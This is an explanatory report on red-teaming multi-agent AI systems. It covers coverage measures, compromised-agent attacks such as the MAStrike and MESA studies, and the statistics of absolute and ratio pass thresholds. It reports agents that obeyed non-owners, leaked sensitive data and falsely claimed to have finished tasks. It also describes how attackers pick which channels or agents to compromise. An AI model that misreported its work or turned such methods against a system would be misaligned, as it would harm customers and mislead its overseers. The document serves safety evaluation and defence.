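Some channels are probably more dangerous than others. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) corrupted the information on one channel at a time and counted an attack as successful if it turned a correct result into a wrong one. The study covered five open models and eight network shapes in about 240,000 runs. In a customer-service system that used five or more agents to decide on refunds and repairs, the most vulnerable 20% of channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks.

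MESA tries to identify these channels in advance. It ranks them by six measures of their position in the network and by two measures from ordinary runs: how much worse the system performs without the channel, and how much worse it performs when the channel carries only empty filler. Li and colleagues judge the ranking by

Coverage(k) = (successful attacks through the k highest-ranked channels) ÷ (successful attacks through all channels)

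Here k is the number of channels, whereas in X-AgentRed's formula it is the number of paths. The denominator also counts attacks rather than parts of the system. Testers don't know the denominator until they have attacked every channel, so they can use the formula to check whether a ranking is good, but not to report progress when they have attacked only some channels.

The top 10% of channels in MESA's ranking accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks. A random 10% accounted for 15.5%, and a perfect ranking would have reached 39.6%. The random figure exceeds 10% because a tenth of a small network rounds up to a whole channel. The six measures based only on a channel's position in the network reached 16.9%, barely better than chance. A tester therefore can't identify the critical channels from a diagram and has to run the system.

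These results come from fairly small models. Channels matter less when agents can check each other's information. In customer service, where each agent held different facts, the average attack success rate was about 35% when the agents formed a chain and 10% when each could write to all the others. In a debate where every agent had the same question, the rate was no more than about 7%.

The attack success rate depends on how the red team distributes its attempts across channels, which complicates pass criteria. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on three of the insurer's 30 channels and never on the others. The success rate is 5% if the red team spreads its attempts evenly and 50% if it attacks only the three weak channels. The system would pass an absolute threshold of 10% in the first case and fail it in the second, so the threshold should apply to the worst channel instead of the average.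 A ratio threshold requires the same spread of attempts against the baseline, which isn't possible when the baseline is a single agent, because it has no channels between agents to attack.

### When several agents are compromised

Testing one channel at a time can miss attacks that need two agents to agree. For example, if an attacker controls only the fraud-detection agent, that agent may pass a false claim, but the approval agent will reject it. If the attacker controls both, neither agent will reject the claim.

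*MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MABench, a benchmark that simulates offices for finance, software engineering and customer relations. In each office, several agents must check a sensitive action before another agent carries it out. An attacker may compromise some of the checking agents but not the one that takes the action. The attack succeeds if the system takes the forbidden action.

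The MAStrike method selects which agents to compromise using the Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much each member contributes to a group's result. An agent's Shapley value here is the average increase in attack success when it joins a group of compromised agents, over all the groups it could join. If attacks through either of two agents alone never succeed but attacks through both succeed 60% of the time, each agent has a Shapley value of 30 percentage points, whereas testing each agent alone would score both at zero.

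An attacker can compromise any subset of n agents, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. Xu and colleagues tested all 64 combinations for the finance office, which has six agents open to attack. The other two offices have more such agents, so the researchers tested a sample of the combinations.

With two compromised agents, MAStrike succeeded in 61.8% of attacks when the office ran on Claude Opus 4.7, 55.6% on GPT-5.5 and 51.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four earlier methods, also given two compromised agents, never exceeded 1.0% on Claude or 2.8% on GPT, although one reached 19.4% on Gemini. A company that used the earlier methods on Claude could have reported an attack success rate of at most 1% for a system that a better red team would break most of the time. Coverage only measures which combinations a red team tried, so evaluators have to judge the quality of the attempts separately.

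Attack quality also affects ratio thresholds. Claude looks like the safest of the three models under the earlier methods but the least safe under MAStrike. If the limit is 1.1 times Gemini's rate, Claude easily passes under TAMAS, an earlier method, with a rate of 0% to Gemini's 15.3%, but fails under MAStrike, where its rate is 1.21 times Gemini's. However, Xu and colleagues developed MAStrike's attacks against Claude and reused them on the other two models, which may explain some or all of the gap. A fair ratio test would use new attacks developed separately against the new system and the baseline, with the same budget for each.

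The customer-relations office was harder to attack, with success rates between 2.5% and 35%. These lower rates may be weak evidence of security, because the agents there often failed at legitimate work too. The systems running on Claude and GPT never succeeded at ordinary tasks involving sales deals, so their failure to approve an improper deal would not be much evidence that they had resisted an attack.

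Few agents had much influence on whether an attack succeeded, and the influential ones differed from task to task. Two agents that were each important did not always make an effective pair, so testers can't find the dangerous pairs by ranking agents individually. Some of Salesforce's safety monitors were also twice as accurate against certain combinations of compromised agents as against others. The insurer has only 15 pairs of agents, so it can test them all.

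### From 4,096 combinations to 240 pairs

An agent can also fail without being compromised. If each of the six agents can work normally, be offline, make unintentional mistakes or be under an attacker's control, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations of conditions, and each would need many test runs.

For tests of this size, testers usually aim to cover every pair of conditions instead. The office has 15 pairs of agents, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of conditions, such as "fraud agent offline, approval agent compromised". That makes 240 pairs of conditions to cover. Each run puts all six agents in some condition, so it covers 15 of the 240. Covering them all therefore takes at least 16 runs, and a workable plan needs a few more.

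The saving depends on the assumption that two conditions are enough to cause a failure. There are 20 groups of three agents, each with 64 combinations of conditions, for a total of 1,280. A plan with 20 runs covers at most 400 of them. If a false payment requires a compromised intake agent, an offline fraud agent and a careless approval agent, a 20-run plan that covers every pair has less than a one-in-three chance of including that case.

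| Set to cover | Size in the claims office | What full coverage can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 6 | Failures that depend on who writes to whom |
| Tools | 12 | Agents that use each other's tools |
| Pairs of an agent and a tool | 72 | Harm from a series of permitted calls |
| Directed message channels | 30 | The price table and other shared files |
| Pairs of compromised agents | 15 | Attacks that need three agents |
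| Pairs of conditions | 240 | Failures that need three conditions |
| All combinations of conditions | 4,096 | Failures that depend on timing or wording |

### Scenarios and the people in them

Developers of self-driving cars had to choose a denominator for coverage earlier, because nobody can list everything that might happen on a road. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated a car on a straight road with one to five pedestrians and compared six ways of controlling the pedestrians. It defines three coverage measures in words instead of formulas. Scenario coverage is the variety of scenes in the tests, including the road and everything moving on it. Situation coverage is how many different starting layouts and conditions for behaviour the tests have produced. Action coverage describes how the pedestrians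 respond to their surroundings.

For the insurer, a situation might be a hailstorm in a town where many policies have just lapsed. A scenario would be how the next month unfolds, and the actions would be what the agents do in response.

High coverage was a poor guide to useful tests. Franco-Vivo counted a test as interesting if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Pedestrians that moved at random scored very high on situation and action coverage, but with one pedestrian only 3.8% of their tests were interesting, compared with 16.0% for a pedestrian that had learned by trial and error. The coverage comparison is somewhat unfair to the skilled pedestrians, because each test ended as soon as it became interesting, which left them less time to add new situations. Even so, a red team judged on coverage could score well by acting at random.

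The results of tests need a denominator too. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations*, a 2025 paper, proposes two:

Percent Negative Agents = (times an agent received an unsafe score) ÷ (times an agent took part in a test) × 100

Percent Negative Scenarios = (scenarios with at least one unsafe agent) ÷ (all scenarios) × 100

In *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations*, an AI model wrote 100 scenarios per experiment for groups drawn at random from a society of 100 agents, with at most ten interactions in each scenario. In one experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate of unsafe behavior was 5.8% per agent and 13% per scenario. The system would therefore pass a 10% limit applied per agent but fail the same limit applied per scenario. The models are now old, but the difference between the two rates does not depend on the model. If each of the six claims agents is unsafe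 in 3% of scenarios, the scenario rate is 3% when they all fail together and 18% when no two fail in the same scenario. An unsafe scenario harms the customer whichever agent caused it, so the scenario rate is the better basis for a pass criterion.

### How many attempts

A red team that tests each item once can report full coverage, but one failed attempt is weak evidence that an item is secure. If an attack has a constant chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that succeeds on average once in 50 attempts has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, 64% in 50 and 95% in 150.

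Kahani and Bagherzadeh allowed five tries per restriction and broke 23 of 248. If each try had a 1-in-50 chance of breaking its restriction, about 24 would be expected to break. The restrictions were probably not equally weak, since some workflows had far more breaches than others, and the tries were not independent, since each drew on the results of the last. But the 225 that held could still include many that an attacker would break with more tries. Kahani and Bagherzadeh warn that finding no violation within the budget does not guarantee safety.

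Jung and colleagues' results suggest that their method would have found more harmful outcomes if they had run more than 250 scenarios per model. They ran five batches of 50 scenarios on each of four models. Across the four models, the first batch produced 33 harmful outcomes and the last produced 41. Some of the later outcomes were variations on earlier ones, because the method deliberately reuses paths that have caused harm. The 192 harmful outcomes followed 190 different planned paths, but they may reflect fewer than 190 different weaknesses.

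A budget can also limit how much of the system an attacker may corrupt at once. When Li and colleagues allowed two corrupted channels, attacks on the channels MESA ranked highest succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 35% for random channels. With five channels the advantage disappeared, partly because two of the eight networks had no more than five channels.

An absolute threshold therefore has to include the number of attempts allowed. A system with a true attack success rate of exactly 1% meets the rule "at most 1% of attempts succeed" but would fail the rule "no attempt succeeds in 100" 63% of the time. The curve that Talokar and colleagues drew for STING plots success against the number of plans tried, which gives a regulator more information than a single rate. For a ratio threshold, both systems need to be tested with the same number of attempts, since almost any system fails after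 enough of them.

### Twenty researchers without a checklist

All these measures start from a list written before the test, but open-ended red-teaming doesn't need one. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory environment. Some interactions were friendly and others were hostile. The agents had persistent memory, email accounts, Discord access and file systems, and could run commands on a computer.

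The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information and used up resources without limit. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

The researchers chose the eleven cases as representative examples and did not run a fixed number of comparable attempts, so the cases do not give a failure rate. The study has no coverage percentage either. It can show that a kind of failure is possible, and it also reports some attempts that the agents resisted. A developer could turn each case into a repeatable scenario and add it to the list for the next round of testing. Coverage would then fall, at least until the red team had run the new scenarios, even though the testing had improved.

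### Does higher coverage mean fewer failures?

None of these studies compares a system's coverage before release with its failures afterwards. The closest evidence concerns ordinary program code. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used open-source agent systems, half of them multi-agent. On average, the developers' own tests ran only 44% of the lines of code that handle the language model's output, for example by choosing which tool to call.

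Xiong and colleagues also planted small faults in the code and found that the tests caught 34% of them on average. Tests with higher coverage generally caught more. RD-Agent's tests covered 5% of the lines and caught 4% of the faults, while Kimi Code's covered 93% and caught 71%. But results could differ widely between systems with similar coverage. Aider's tests covered 54% of the lines and caught 35% of the faults, while OpenClaw's covered 57% and caught 53%.

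They then built a tool that writes tests for this code and tried it on 250 bugs that developers had found in the past. It caught 43 and missed 207, while the best existing tool caught 2. The new tool also increased coverage much more than the others, so coverage and bug-finding rose together.

Hui and colleagues' comparison of FLARE with three older testing tools shows why coverage alone isn't enough. FLARE covered 91% of the behaviours of individual agents, and the best older tool covered about 90%. But FLARE found 61 failures, five of which were crashes, while the older tools found between two and six each, all of them crashes. FLARE used AI graders to compare the record of each run with what the agents were supposed to do, whereas the older tools detected only crashes. A tool that detects only crashes can cover a behaviour without detecting that it is wrong. In one failure FLARE found,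 for example, an agent instructed to analyse property in Rome analysed property in Milan.

Low coverage is a more reliable sign of poor testing than high coverage is of good testing. A red team knows nothing about channels it has never tried, but even if it has tried them all, it may have used weak attacks, too few attempts or a poor grader.

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that there is no widely accepted standard for judging whether an agent has been tested enough. Developers rely on their own judgement about unusual cases, samples of past runs and acceptable failure rates, so their results are hard to compare across projects. Only about 7% to 8% of the tests in open-source agent projects address security, performance, privacy or similar requirements. Huo and colleagues call for measures that cover tool use, delegation, memory and side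 effects, and that account for agents behaving differently each time.

A regulator could set a minimum for small systems before a general standard exists. It could require a red team to attack every pairing of an agent with a tool it is forbidden to use, every open message channel and every pair of agents, with a stated number of attempts on each. For the claims office, that makes 60 + 30 + 15 = 105 items, or 10,500 attempts at 100 per item. With 100 attempts on an item, the red team would almost certainly find a weakness that can be exploited in 5% of attempts, but would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing one that can be exploited in 1%. The insurer would also have to add its shared files to the list and reserve part of the budget for testers who are free to ignore the list.

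## Statistical theory: what absolute and ratio thresholds can show

A test without failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit, and more episodes allow a lower limit. A few hundred episodes can be enough for an absolute threshold, but a ratio threshold may take many thousands because the developer has to measure two failure rates precisely enough to divide one by the other.

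### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its episodes, and the episodes are independent. The chance that n episodes in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a limit with 95% confidence, the developer needs so many clean episodes that a system exactly at the limit would produce them at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

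A limit of 1% requires 299 clean episodes, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. For small limits, three divided by the limit is a good approximation of the number required.

The 95% applies to the rule, not to any particular system. A system that fails in more than 1% of episodes has less than a 5% chance of passing. But if companies submitted only such systems, every system that passed would be over the 1% limit.

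Each failure during the test raises the number of episodes needed to show that the failure rate is below a given limit. For a 5% limit at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control programs trained by trial and error, gives 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, the same method gives 299, 473 and 628.

The insurer's 200 episodes were too few to show that the system meets a 1% limit at this confidence, because even 200 episodes without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below 1.5%. They were enough to show that the system exceeds the limit, though narrowly, because the six failures give a 95% interval for the failure rate of about 1.1% to 6.4%.

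A test that allows no failures in 299 episodes can reject systems that are well within the limit. A system that fails in 0.5% of episodes, half the permitted rate, passes only 22% of the time. If the test instead allows up to 12 failures in 2,000 episodes, the same system passes 79% of the time, and a system at the 1% limit still passes less than 5% of the time. The longer test mainly protects the developer from having a good system rejected by chance, so a regulator could let the company choose between the two tests.

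However, the company must choose its plan before testing. Suppose it stops after 299 episodes if all are clean, and otherwise continues to 473 and, if needed, 628, passing the system as soon as the failure count is low enough. Each check is valid alone, but together they give a system at the 1% limit about a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next episode contains a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. It is based on a method for estimating how many animals belong to undiscovered species. That method divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If the insurer's six failures were four cases of price drift, one forged photograph and one double payment,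 then two types appeared once, and the estimated chance of a new type in the next episode is 2 in 200, or 1%.

The bound assumes that test episodes resemble those in deployment, or differ from them in a known way. It also applies only to a fixed system. If the insurer repairs each fault as it appears, the repairs may introduce new faults, and the earlier episodes are then weak evidence about the repaired system.

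### Failures per year

The expected number of failures in use is the failure rate times the number of episodes. Suppose the insurer runs separate claims offices in 20 regions, and each office's month of work is equivalent to one thirty-day episode, for a total of 240 episodes a year. At a failure rate of 1%, the insurer should expect 2.4 failures a year, and if the episodes are independent, it has a 91% chance of at least one. At 0.1%, it should expect one failure about every four years. If it can tolerate only one failure in ten years, it needs a limit of 1 in 2,400 episodes, which takes about 7,200 test episodes without a failure to support.

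When harm takes several steps, multiplying the chances of success at each step can greatly underestimate the risk if an agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests in which an agent tries each milestone of a dangerous task from a prepared starting point and never succeeds. Suppose the task has k milestones, each with a small chance p of success, and the agent can make B attempts in total. If every failed attempt sends it back to the beginning, its chance of completing the task is roughly B × pᵏ. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the chance is roughly (B × p)ᵏ ÷ k!. With four milestones, a 1-in-1,000 chance of success at each and 100 attempts, the chance of completing the task is about 1 in 10 billion with resets and 1 in 240,000 without.

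The same test results can therefore support very different amounts of deployment. If an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, testers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of passing all four in deployment is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts, provided each failure erases all progress. If the agent keeps its progress, that limit holds for only 10 attempts. Agents that share files can probably preserve each other's progress, so testers of a multi-agent system should not assume that failures erase it. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the test's prepared starting points, which the test can't confirm.

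### Episodes, not agents

A test with ten agents in every episode produces ten results per episode, and it is tempting to count them all. But the agents share messages, files and often a model, so when one fails the others are more likely to fail as well. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, there applied to groups of similar prompts:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

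Effective sample size = n ÷ design effect

Here n is the number of results, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. In 100 episodes with ten agents each, n is 1,000 and m is 10. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 1,000 agent results provide about as much information as 182 independent results.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) measured about 0.52 among the answers of five models. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same correction to teams of agents, on the grounds that agents conform to each other when they interact.

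If all 1,000 results are clean, a developer who treats them as independent would report a failure rate below 0.3%. Using the effective sample size of 182 raises that bound to roughly 1.6%, and counting only the 100 episodes raises it to 3%. The 3% figure is the relevant one for a limit on failures per episode, and it doesn't require an estimate of ρ. Larger teams don't make up for too few episodes, because the effective number of results per episode can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is two when ρ is 0.5.

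Episodes can be correlated too, for example when 100 short ones continue from the same saved state. If the correlation between them is only 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, and the 100 episodes give about as much information as nine independent ones. This is another reason to start from several saved histories.

### The uncertainty in a ratio

A ratio threshold limits

R = (a ÷ n₁) ÷ (b ÷ n₂)

where the new system failed in a of n₁ episodes and the baseline in b of n₂. The usual approximate 95% interval runs from R × e^(−1.96s) to R × e^(1.96s), with

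s = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

Suppose the new system fails in 4 of 1,000 episodes and the baseline in 2 of 1,000. R is 2 and s is 0.865, so the interval runs from about 0.4 to 11. The new system may be less than half as likely to fail as the baseline, or eleven times as likely, so the ratio is still very uncertain after 2,000 episodes. But the new system's 1,000 episodes are enough to support an absolute limit of 1%, which takes 913 episodes when there are four failures.

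The difference arises because the width of the interval depends mostly on the number of failures, and safe systems produce few. Suppose the two systems are equally safe and fail equally often in testing. The upper end of the interval falls below 1.5 only if each system has failed about 47 times, which takes about 23,000 episodes each at a failure rate of 0.2%. A limit of 1.1 requires nearly 850 failures each, or more than 400,000 episodes each. Even with this many episodes, the upper end of the interval would exceed the limit by chance about half the time.

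In the insurer's earlier comparison, the new version met a limit of 1.1 because both versions failed in 3% of episodes. If each rate came from 200 episodes, this is weak evidence, because the interval for the ratio runs from 0.33 to 3.0. The insurer would need about 27,000 episodes of each version to support a limit of 1.1 at that failure rate.

### When the two thresholds disagree

An absolute limit of 1% and a ratio limit of 1.5 lead to opposite decisions on these two systems, each tested in 1,000 episodes and compared with a baseline tested in another 1,000.

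| Failure rate | Baseline's rate | Absolute limit of 1% | Ratio limit of 1.5 | Extra failures per 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.2% | Pass | Fail, at 2.0 | 200 |
| 22% | 20% | Fail | Pass, at 1.1 | 2,000 |

Accounting for uncertainty doesn't correct the ratio rule's result in the second row, because the whole interval, from 0.93 to 1.30, is under the limit. The rule rejects the system that adds 200 failures and accepts the one that adds 2,000. A company could also make the 0.4% system look harmless by comparing success rates, which are 99.6% and 99.8%, a ratio of 0.998. A rule therefore has to specify that the ratio is between failure rates.

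The ratio has an advantage when nobody knows how hard the scenarios are. Suppose the claims office fails in 10% of storm months and 0.1% of quiet ones, and the old version fails in 5% and 0.1%. Testing only storm months instead of only quiet ones raises the measured failure rate from 0.1% to 10%, but raises the ratio only from 1 to 2. If 1 month in 20 has a storm, the true failure rate in use is about 0.6%, which is under 1%, and the true ratio is 1.7. Testers can get almost any failure rate by choosing the scenarios, but their choice affects the ratio less.

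They can reduce this problem by drawing scenarios from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared misbehaviour rates in simulated use with the rates after release and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of comparable cases, more often than a set of deliberately hard prompts did. This is encouraging for absolute limits, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee that each estimate is close. Estimates that were all half the true rate would correlate just as well. The study compared two versions of a model, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which had a record of real use. A new kind of agent team has none.

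The other argument for a ratio is that it can isolate the effect of interaction between agents. If a single agent and a team run on the same model and do the same tasks, as in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, comparing them removes failures that the model would have produced anyway. *HARP* (2026) uses an amplification ratio, which divides the increase in harm across the system by the size of the local change that caused it. In the claims office, a 3% bias in the valuation agent's estimates leads to an 81% overpayment by day twenty, an amplification of 27. An engineer can use this number to find the feedback loop, but a regulator can't use it to decide whether to allow the system, because a harm amplified 27 times may still be tiny.

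### Choosing the baseline

Reid and colleagues list four possible baselines: a single agent, a human team, the best theoretically possible result, and the system's own performance when it was first deployed. The ratio means something different with each baseline, and a developer who is free to choose can pick whichever gives the lowest ratio.

Comparing a team of agents with a single agent shows the effect of interaction, but some failures require more than one agent. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), which makes this comparison, could not compute one of its safety scores for single agents because the score covers rules about sharing information and communicating between agents. The single-agent failure rate for such failures is zero by definition, so the ratio of the team's rate to the single agent's is undefined.

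A baseline that can fail may still have no failures during the test. If the new system fails twice in 1,000 episodes and the baseline never does, the ratio of their failure rates is infinite. Statisticians often add half a failure to each count, which gives a ratio of 5, but the 95% confidence interval then runs from 0.24 to 104. That interval is too wide for a regulator to base a decision on the ratio.

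A human team is the natural baseline when agents replace people. If the insurer's clerks overpaid by more than 25% in 2% of months, a system that does so in 3% of months has a ratio of 1.5. However, few companies are likely to have recorded their staff's mistakes under the same definition, and putting clerks through hundreds of simulated months would be expensive. The theoretical optimum does not work as a baseline for failure rates, because a perfect claims office would never overpay and the ratio would require dividing by zero. It is more useful as a baseline for amounts, such as total payments divided by the true cost of repairs.

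An earlier version of the system is the easiest baseline to obtain, because the developer already has it, but using it favors developers with poor past records. Under a ratio limit of 1.1, a company whose last version failed in 10% of episodes may release one that fails in 11%. A competitor that improves from 0.2% to 0.1% and then returns to 0.2% exceeds the limit, although it would have passed if its rate had stayed at 0.2%.

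Small permitted increases also accumulate. If each release may fail 1.1 times as often as the one before, ten releases can raise the rate to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original. A system that started at 0.5% would then fail in 1.3% of episodes, although every release passed. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing with performance at first deployment, which avoids this because the baseline stays fixed. The developer then has to keep the original system working, or at least keep its test records, and run old and new versions on the same scenarios.

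### No worse by a stated margin

Developers often release an update if tests find no statistically significant increase in failures. Under this rule, poor testing makes approval more likely because it can miss a real increase. For example, if the old version fails in 1 of 20 episodes and the update fails in 3 of 20, the difference is not significant, so the update would pass with three times the observed failure rate.

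Drug regulators deal with the same problem by requiring evidence of *non-inferiority*, meaning that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, defines the margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice. The tester sets the margin before seeing the data, and the new system passes only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference is below it. Too little data counts against the new system, because a small test has a wide interval. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a version of the test for clustered data, such as repeated episodes from one scenario.

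*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares release rules by simulating an update tested on 32 groups of cases, such as languages or kinds of customer, with 512 cases in each. The update was slightly too harmful in one group and good in all the others. It was released in 99.7% of trials under a rule that blocks release only when harm is detected, in 41% under a rule that uses only the best estimate, and in 2.6% under a non-inferiority rule.

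Testing many candidates on the same data also makes it more likely that a harmful one passes. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates this way, the chance that at least one passed was 97.5%. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Developers of multi-agent systems could easily make this mistake, since it takes little effort to try a hundred variations of the agents' instructions and submit the best one. They should choose the candidate on one set of episodes and certify it on another.

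Strict rules also reject good updates. In Zhang and colleagues' real-data experiments, on recognising handwritten digits, the procedure never had enough evidence to certify an update, so it kept the old model every time. Keeping the old model is safe only if the old model is safe. The first release of a multi-agent system has no earlier version to keep, so the only fallback is not to deploy it.

The margin can apply to the difference between two failure rates instead of their ratio, which seems better for safety. The difference is defined even when the baseline never fails, and it measures the harm that the new system adds. For the systems in the table, the differences are 0.2 and 2 percentage points, which ranks them correctly.

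A combined rule might require the failure rate to be below 1% and the increase over a fixed baseline to be below 0.5 points, both at the upper end of the interval. The system that fails in 22% of episodes would exceed both limits. The system that fails in 0.4% would meet the absolute limit after 1,000 episodes, but the upper end of its increase would be 0.68 points, so the developer would have to continue testing. If the rates stayed the same over 3,000 episodes of each system, the upper end would fall to 0.48 points and the system would pass.

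A system has to meet both the absolute and the ratio threshold. If meeting either one were enough, a company could pass a dangerous system by comparing it with a worse one. The ratio can still be useful as a warning. If a team of agents fails twice as often as a single agent, someone should read the failure records, even when both rates are low enough to allow release.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

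*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a tool for testing agents that computes a 95% interval for an agent's success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the evidence is insufficient, and the verdict is "inconclusive". Suppose the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. The interval begins at about 79% after 50 runs and about 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs it begins just above 85%, and the agent passes.

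When an agent is compared with a baseline, it fails if the drop in its success rate is statistically significant and at least as large as a margin set in advance. It passes if the drop is not significant and the test was large enough to detect a drop the size of the margin. Without this minimum test size, a company could pass its system by testing too little, as it could if the test only looked for evidence of harm.

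AgentAssay then uses the verdicts to decide whether a system can be deployed. A pass leads to deployment if coverage is also high enough, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person. If managers may approve an inconclusive system, a company with a deadline has a reason to keep its tests too small to give a clear result, which could defeat the purpose of testing. A stricter rule would require the company to either test more or not release the system.

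Cost limits the number of test runs. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 2,995 episodes would cost about $15,000 to $45,000 even if running a whole team cost no more than running one agent. For routine checks, he recommends at most 30 runs per scenario. That is enough to detect a drop of 15 percentage points, but 30 runs without a failure can only rule out failure rates above 9.5%.

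The tool saves money by checking the evidence after every run and stopping when it is clear. Its error rates account for the repeated checks. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78%. It saves much less on safe systems with rare failures. To decide between failure rates of 0.1% and 1% with a 5% risk of error each way, it needs 326 clean episodes before it can pass a system, slightly more than the fixed test. It saves a lot on bad systems, because two failures in the first 180 episodes are enough to reject one.

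### Fully safe runs and average scores

Calculating a failure rate requires deciding what makes a whole episode a failure. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on this decision. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work. They tested single agents, not teams, but the scoring problem is the same. Three models each attempted 12 tasks, such as welcoming new employees and answering questions about a late delivery. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times per model.

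Each task had its own list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email contained a password. Baek and colleagues report both the average share of safety criteria met and the share of runs that met all of them. When Singapore ran the six tasks that Korea had designed, one model met 84.6% of the safety criteria, but only 36.5% of its runs met all of them. Its failure rate was therefore 15.4% by the first measure and 63.5% by the second.

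This gap is expected when small risks add up. If an agent meets each of five independent criteria 90% of the time, it meets all five only 59% of the time. Meeting the other criteria doesn't help a customer whose card number has leaked, so a limit on harm should use the share of fully safe runs. The average score better shows developers how close they are to meeting all the criteria, and it responds to small improvements even when almost no run is fully safe.

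An agent can also appear safe by failing to do its job. For example, an agent that never sends an email can't leak a password in it. Baek and colleagues mark safety criteria that can't be assessed for this reason as not applicable, leave them out of the safety score and report how many there were. The share reached 19.1% for one model in Korea's tests. A team of agents that stalls halfway through a claim would similarly avoid overpaying, so its developer should report stalled episodes separately from safe ones. An agent can also complete its task and still be unsafe. In the late-delivery task, where a pushy customer asked for confidential details about suppliers, two models completed the task correctly in all of Singapore's runs, but none of those runs was fully safe.

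The results also show limits to how much a ratio can correct for the test environment. On the six Singaporean tasks, model A's share of runs that were not fully safe was 1.07 times model C's in Singapore's environment but 0.82 times model C's in Korea's. With about 60 runs per model, chance could explain the reversal, but a rule that compared the rates without an interval would still have produced opposite decisions in the two countries.

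### When the grader is wrong

Both institutes used an AI model as the grader and had people check about a tenth of the runs. In Singapore's checks, the grader agreed with people on 99.3% of individual criteria but on only 91.7% of whole runs. Korea's figure for individual criteria was 95.6%. These are good results for an AI grader, but disagreement on one run in twelve is far too much when testing for a limit of one failure in 100.

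Two error rates matter here. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of clean episodes that it wrongly flags. Together they determine what the developer sees:

Flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

When nearly all episodes are free of failures, even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which the true rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, so about half of the flagged cases are false positives.

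Grader error can reverse both kinds of decision. A grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 1.36% of episodes from the system that fails in 0.4% of episodes, and 1.18% from its baseline, which fails in 0.2%. The new system would then wrongly fail the absolute limit of 1%. False positives add about one percentage point to both rates, which moves the ratio towards 1, from 2.0 to 1.15, so the system would also wrongly pass the ratio limit of 1.5.

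If the developer knows the grader's error rates, the formula can be solved for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this correction, which comes from epidemiology:

True rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the right error rates, the correction recovers the true rate of 0.4% from the flagged rate of 1.36%. But if the developer believes the false-positive rate is 0.8% instead of 1%, the estimate is 0.62%, and at 1.2% it is 0.18%. To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, people would have to check about 9,500 clean episodes. It is often less work to have people review every flagged episode, which removes the false alarms directly.

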